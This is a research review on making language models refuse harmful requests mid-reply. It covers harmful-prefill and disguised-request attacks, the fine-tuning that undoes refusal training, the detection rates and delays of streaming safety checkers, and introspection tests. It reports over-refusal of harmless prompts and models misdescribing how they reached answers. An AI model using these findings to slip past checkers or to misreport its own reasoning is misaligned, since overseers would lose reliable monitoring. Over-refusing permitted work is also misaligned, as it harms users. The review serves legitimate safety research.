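Retraining made the model's answers slightly worse. In a comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining.

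This training addresses cases where the model recognises a harmful request but does not refuse it. The examples state the request openly, so the model can recognise it from the start and has to learn to refuse partway through an answer. The training might have helped Claude stop after "To make a bomb", when the relevant features were already active, but it would not obviously have helped at "BOMB", when Claude had not yet connected the word with the request.

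Later tests found that the effect weakens when the harmful opening is longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025), models with this training refused only about 40% of the time after a harmful opening of 500 tokens, five times the longest opening used in the original training. Further training can also undo most of the effect. After just 50 steps on harmless instructions, one model's refusal rate after a 100-token harmful opening dropped from 90% to 10%.

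Lyu and colleagues moved the harmful text instead of lengthening it, placing a short harmful passage inside a reply that began as a refusal. Ordinary chat models usually continued from the harmful passage, even after a long refusal. A Llama 2 model trained on examples like those of Qi and colleagues continued from it in 18% to 34% of cases, depending on the length of the passage, compared with 4% to 21% when the passage came at the start.

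They then trained the model to recover from harmful passages at many positions. For each example, they tried 32 random positions and used the one where the model most strongly favoured continuing the harm over refusing. This cut the rate for passages inside a refusal to 3–6%, but the model did no better than before on harmful openings. It seems to have learned to recover in the situations it practised, and only partly in others.

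The order of training may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training with a staged curriculum suppressed unsafe replies more strongly at almost every token. Average suppression over tokens 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale.

### Letting a model take words back

If a model begins a harmful answer and then refuses, the harmful beginning stays in its reply. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write a reset token when a reply has become unsafe. The software then returns only the text after that token. The discarded text stays in the model's context, so the model can use it when it starts again.

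The researchers suspected that a model can judge safety more easily once part of a reply exists. If so, resetting should help both when the model recognises a harmful request late and when it recognises one but doesn't refuse. The model only has to notice the problem before it finishes replying.

On 1,033 harmful prompts, the method reduced the rate of unsafe replies by a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters from about 5% to 1.5%. When the model was given a harmful opening to continue, the rate fell from 85% to 2.6%. But when the researchers sampled ten replies to each prompt, 16% of the prompts still produced at least one unsafe reply.

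After training on examples of resets, the model reset on only 0.2% of the prompts. After further training on pairs of better and worse replies, it reset on 49.9%, about ten times the rate at which the comparison model produced unsafe replies (about 5%). The researchers acknowledge that the model sometimes discarded safe text. It may also have begun more replies badly because it could discard them.

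On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first usable word, and the model produced 12% less usable text per second. The model almost never reset in tests unrelated to safety.

Restarting a long, useful reply because of one bad sentence is wasteful, so *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a way to go back only as far as the problem and rewrite that passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this. Its models write one token that names the type of violation and another that gives the number of tokens to delete, then continue from there.

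They trained the models by reinforcement learning, with another language model as critic:

| What the model does | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Writes a safe reply without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Leaves a harmful passage in place | −1 |

Across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the rate of harmful replies to harmful queries fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Training took about 800 GPU hours per model.

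To measure how much the deletions contributed, the researchers blocked them in a trained model. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 1% to 18%, or to 7% when they blocked deletions only in the middle of a reply. So the model's safety depended partly on deleting harmful text after writing it. Training did little to discourage this, because it rewarded a successful correction as much as a reply that was safe throughout.

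If a chatbot displays its answer as it writes, the user may read a harmful passage before the model deletes it. The software can hide the deletion only if it holds back enough text, and Sel and colleagues suggest a small buffer.

In *SafeRI* (2026), a model that processes images as well as text learns to break off openly with a sentence such as "I should stop here" and then continue safely, much as Claude did with "However". Before each token, a detector checks the model's activity to determine whether to switch this behaviour on. The switch takes effect only on the next forward pass, because the model has already calculated the scores for the current token.

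### Reasoning as a chance to recognise the request

Written reasoning addresses late recognition more directly, because a model can use it to decode a disguised request and read the result before starting its reply. The model still has to refuse the request once it has recognised it, and reasoning does not reliably make refusal more likely. Qwen3 models can answer with reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes using the same weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for four small Qwen3 models, and *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports results for three, two of them larger. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe final answer.

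| Parameters | Study | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | Latif and colleagues | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | Latif and colleagues | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | Latif and colleagues | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | Latif and colleagues | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 14 billion | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 32.3% | 35.6% |
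| 32 billion | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Reasoning made every model less safe, though some differences were small. *SafeRBench* (2025) found the same in the smallest Qwen3 model and in one with 235 billion parameters, but in mid-sized versions reasoning lowered the risk and led to more refusals. The studies used different prompts and judged the answers differently, which may explain the disagreement.

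*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why reasoning often fails to help. The study covered four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A probe on the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with 76% to 88% accuracy, adjusted for the numbers of refusals and non-refusals. The identity of that token was almost useless for predicting this.

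They also cut the reasoning off at different points and sampled eight final answers from each. If q is the share of answers that refuse, their measure of how open the outcome remains is

4q(1 − q).

The measure is 1 when half the answers refuse and about 0.19 when 95% of them make the same choice. Its average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning.

Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts switched at least once between favouring a refusal and favouring an answer. These switches look like deliberation, but most made no significant difference to the final answers. Those that did nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text implied, so the models can use such reasoning.

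Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B refused more harmful and harmless requests, while the other three models answered more of both.

These results may be weak evidence about disguised requests. A plainly worded request is like the recall questions, on which DeepSeek-R1 had its answer from the beginning. The model can recognise such a request at once, and deciding early to refuse it is not a fault. A request hidden in an acrostic is more like the counting task, where the answer became readable only after the model finished counting. Ri and colleagues pooled thousands of prompts, so their averages could hide a small group of requests for which reasoning matters much more.

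Even with an acrostic, a model may commit to answering before it has decoded the hidden word. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that the effects of particular opening sentences carry over between models trained to imitate the same larger model, so several models could share this weakness.

Attempts to make models' reasoning more careful have often just made them refuse more. One training method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. Inserting safety reminders into the Olmo model's reasoning had a similar effect.

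*ShallowDefend* (2026) uses a more specific format, in which the model writes an assessment, then a decision, and then its reply. Training had its largest effect around the decision, rather than at the opening tokens, and little effect on the text after it. When the experimenters overwrote the decision, they could make the reply safer or less safe. The model therefore acts on what it has written, so a wrong decision tends to produce a wrong reply.

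A model's reasoning can also contain harmful instructions even when its answer is a refusal. Because open models usually show their reasoning to the user, Latif and colleagues score it separately from the answer. *Self-ReSET* (2026) tries to correct the problem by training models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. In one published example, the trained model recovers midway and politely refuses, and in another its reasoning never becomes unsafe.

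### Checking a reply as the model writes it

A separate check can stop a reply even when the model would continue. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, compared three designs on Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a second language model that reads the text token by token. SingProbe is a probe on the writing model's activity. Their own design, ToRA, adds small trainable components to the upper half of the writing model's layers and runs this modified copy alongside the original.

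They set each checker's threshold to flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of a set of safe replies, then tested the checker on 813 unsafe ones.

| Checker | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Median delay at 5% and 1% | Extra time per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 61.0% | 7 and 17 tokens | 86% |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 48.5% | 7 and 12 tokens | 1.6% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% | 5 and 8 tokens | 3.5% |

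Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high if harmful replies are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 replies are unsafe. At the stricter setting, Qwen3Guard-Stream would catch 61 of the unsafe replies and wrongly stop about 1,000 safe ones.

The delays are approximate because, as *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out, the set of 813 replies marks the sentence in which the harm begins, not the exact token. There may be no exact token, since harm often depends on how words combine. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) therefore argues for testing checkers on replies with a long safe opening, to see whether they avoid flagging the safe part and promptly flag the harm once it begins.

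*Any-Depth Alignment* describes a check that uses the model's tendency to refuse at the start of a reply. At regular intervals, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The model then writes up to 20 tokens in the copy, and if these contain a refusal, the software stops the real reply. When a reply began with 100 tokens of harmful text, Claude Sonnet 4 normally refused to continue less than 25% of the time. With the check, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

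This is good evidence that the model can recognise harmful text without refusing. It could recognise the harm when the format prompted it to start afresh, but it usually kept going when it was partway through a turn.

A faster version skips the 20 tokens and applies a probe to the model's activity at the added tokens. It caught nearly all harmful replies in the open models at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, with few false alarms, and each check took about 25 milliseconds. Because the probe learned from labelled examples, its success is weaker evidence of the model's own judgement than the refusals are.

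The same experiments suggest that such checks could help when a model recognises a harmful request late. Right after the prompt, the model's activity looked similar for many harmful and harmless conversations, some of which used jailbreaks. The two kinds of conversation became easier to tell apart at the added tokens as the reply grew longer, so a check during the reply can catch a request that a check on the prompt would miss.

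The check has to run often enough to catch a short lapse. In the jailbreak experiments it ran every 25 tokens, and the researchers also give every 100 tokens as an example. Claude's lapse in the acrostic case lasted little more than a sentence, so a check every 100 tokens would probably have come after Claude had refused.

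## Whether a model can tell which words it intended

Outside checks on a model's reply would matter less if the model could accurately report what it was about to write, or whether it had intended what it wrote. But a model can give the right answer and still wrongly describe how it reached that answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it wrote that it had carried the one. In fact it had estimated the size of the sum and separately looked up the last digit, 5. Neither result gives the answer alone, but if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

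Claude could have learned to describe carrying the one from texts that teach addition, and learned its actual method by having to predict correct sums. Nothing in that process would make the description match the method, so a model can use a method it doesn't report. An intention to write a particular word might be easier to report, because the model could compare the word in the text with something it had computed earlier.

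### Disowning "bread"

Lindsey (2026, first published online in 2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, could tell which words they intended. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in the model's reply with a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

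Lindsey then repeated the test, adding a "bread" vector to the model's activity at the tokens of the user's sentence, before the reply. To make the vector, Lindsey took the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. With the vector, Opus 4.1 tended to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. In the published "bread" example, it then backed away from its reason as bizarre.

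The main measure was how often a model called the word an accident, across 50 pairs of sentences and words. Lindsey plots these rates without stating them in the text. Several controls narrow down the explanation:

- A vector for some other random word did not have the same effect, so disturbing the model is not enough.
- Adding the "bread" vector after the reply, while the user asks about the accident, did not have a similar effect either. The vector has to come before the word.
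- Lindsey also asked the model to copy out the sentence, to check that the vector had not simply overwritten what it read.

The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, though many of the other models showed it to some degree. In Opus 4.1 it peaked at a layer slightly over halfway through the model. A layer about two-thirds of the way through, which had worked best in Lindsey's other tests, was not effective here.

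The text is identical with and without the vector, so a model that judged only from the text would give the same answer both times. The model's answer changes, so it must be using something it computed at the earlier positions. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads compare the written word with the model's earlier prediction, and that their attention scores would be high when the two match. Lindsey did not look for these heads.

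### Whether the word was intended or merely fits

A simpler explanation is that the model judges whether "bread" suits the sentence. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because a transformer can access earlier text only through its activity at those positions. Adding "bread" there may make the model treat the sentence as partly about bread, and the word would then suit it. The copying test does little to rule this out either, since a model could copy the words using early layers while later layers represent a different topic.

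The place of the injection also favours this explanation, because the vector goes into the user's sentence, while an intention to open the reply with "bread" would most naturally form just before the reply. But the vector comes from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, so it may carry some intention as well as the topic. Lindsey describes a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the model works out again from the raw text what it would have said, and at the other, it reads back a stored prediction. The results rule out the first extreme but don't establish the second.

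In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied the same ability in open models. They first gave a chat model and its base version eight open-ended prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each. The chat model's replies kept to the same few topics, while the base model's varied much more. As with the animal stories, this is consistent with the chat model choosing its topic early but doesn't prove that it did.

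They then told Llama-3.1-70B to answer a user's question and afterwards report whether someone else had supplied the start of its answer. After it answered, they replaced the model's stored activity for the question with activity from a more specific question, but left the activity for the answer unchanged.

| What the answer contains | Question swapped in | Usual verdict | Verdict after the swap |
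| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A food the model chose freely | "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| An inserted opening about haggis | "Describe haggis" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The false alarm in the first row appeared for all eight topics, though not every time they tried the swap. The second row covers the five topics on which the model reliably noticed a short inserted opening. Before the swap, the model's probability of answering "prefilled" was between 56% and 99%. After the swap, it fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

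Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between a stored intention and the answer, but the model could instead be checking only whether the answer suits the question. The swapped-in question asks about haggis, so an answer about haggis fits it and an answer about another food doesn't, and such a check would give the same verdicts. The swap does show that the model uses its stored activity when it makes the report, but a model that rereads the question would also do that.

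A further test suggests that the verdict doesn't come from a running measure of how improbable the text was, which is one version of the simpler explanation. The model has an internal representation of how surprising each token is, roughly −log p, where p is the probability it had given that token. Swapping only the part that lay along this representation and related ones did not change the verdict, while swapping the rest reproduced the whole effect.

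A more informative test would swap activity between two questions that both leave the topic open but usually lead the model to different foods. An answer about haggis would fit both questions equally well, so a verdict that still followed the swapped activity would be much better evidence of a stored choice.

### How newer models recognise inserted text

A model can also recognise inserted text by outward signs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than any that Lindsey studied. They collected harmless preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, that a model expressed consistently across seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether it had written that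 text.

Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. Averaging the success rates on inserted and genuine text gives an accuracy of 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the most helpful prompting, it recognised 95% of inserted reasoning.

The model often returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. It did this in 28% of cases where the inserted text was an earlier turn. In another 4%, it identified the insertion but kept the inserted preference. Across models, recognising an insertion and resisting it were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). A model's behaviour can therefore show the influence of its usual preference even when its report does not.

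Style strongly affected recognition. Anthropic's models recognised inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had rephrased it, but they did not consistently resist it more. In longer transcripts of programming work, GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim work as its own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 sometimes pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages.

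Wang and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity, so their results can't show whether any of these judgements also used a stored intention. Style is less likely to explain the results of Lindsey's test, because a single word such as "bread" has little style to recognise. When a model correctly says "I didn't write that" about a longer passage, it may be judging by style, so the answer is poor evidence that the model remembers what it meant to write.

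### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey also told models that researchers could inject a "thought" into their activity and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the injected word, because afterwards it could read the word in its own reply. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything and described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters — wait, that's odd". As with "BOMB" in the acrostic, the model wrote the word before recognising it.

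An injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's detection accuracy, adjusted for its usual preference for "no", reached 97.3% for strong injections in the first layer. But the same injections pushed it about as far towards "yes" on questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment as they did on the detection question, with shifts in score of 3.19 and 3.22.

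Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so this objection doesn't directly apply to that model. Even the small Llama model did well on tasks where a bias towards "yes" wouldn't help. It was up to 88% accurate at identifying which of ten sentences had received an injection, and up to 83% accurate at identifying which of two had received the stronger one. It could do this only when the injections were in early layers.

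*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma-3-27B detects injected concepts. By default, "gate" features promote the answer "No". An injected concept activates many earlier features, each providing weak evidence of something unusual, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relies on mostly separate mechanisms in other layers.

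The ability came from training on pairs of better and worse replies, and was absent after training on example replies alone. Safety training seems to hide some of it, since removing the model's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms also rose from 0% to 7.3%. So a model's denial that it notices anything is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

Noticing that something is unusual requires much less than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" about three-quarters of the time, regardless of the injected concept.

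Models may not be specifically detecting interference with their activity. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition. They failed to distinguish it from actual injection even when they could choose "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer.

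Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anomalies in general. This would also explain the prefill result. "Bread" would clash with the model's earlier activity, the clash would lead it to say "accident", and adding a matching vector would remove the clash. The model could do all this without representing that it had intended a word. However, when Lederman and Mahowald replaced a model's "Ok" with an out-of-place word such as "Bread", neither of their models falsely reported an injected thought, so an odd word in a model's own reply is not always enough to trigger such a report.

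*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can report on its past activity. The researchers injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed an earlier exchange, then removed the injection before asking the model about it. The text of the exchange was fixed, so the only trace of the injection was in the model's stored activity. The model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3%, but rose to 39.9% when the prompt explained how such introspection might work. Without an injection, it was 0.8%. The same explanation made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate, so the best prompt may differ between models.

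### Naming the word in advance

All of these tests concern something that has already happened. In the prefill test, the model only has to accept or reject a word that is already in the text, which is easier than naming a word it has yet to write. The evidence on whether a model can report its words in advance comes from self-prediction tests, such as asking it for the k-th word of an answer it has not begun.

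A model can make a correct prediction in such a test without reading a plan. Singh and colleagues point out that it could work out internally what it would answer and report the relevant part. It would then be using information an outsider lacks, but it would be producing the answer only when asked about it, not inspecting an intention it already had.

The model could also have learned which words go with which prompts. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain questions with arbitrary words. Afterwards it was better at saying what its first or second word would be, although they had never trained it to do this.

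They also gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. This may not show advance knowledge of a decision, because asking for a prediction may simply make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. In Qwen3-32B, the request spread the model's attention more widely over the text, which Naphade and colleagues suggest leads to a broader analysis.

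Studies give mixed results on whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. Song and colleagues replied in 2025 that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own past results and had them predict their rates of behaviour. These predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.19, while those of an outside model with the same records reached 0.28. The models did no better with their own record than with another model's.

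None of these experiments tests whether a model can report a plan that researchers have already located. Researchers could test this with the rhyming couplet by stopping Claude at the newline, asking which word the next line will end with, and seeing whether injecting "green" changes its report as well as the line. They would also need to inject "green" at other positions, where it didn't change the rhyme in the original experiment. If injecting it there also changed the report, Claude would only be repeating a word that the injection had made more likely.
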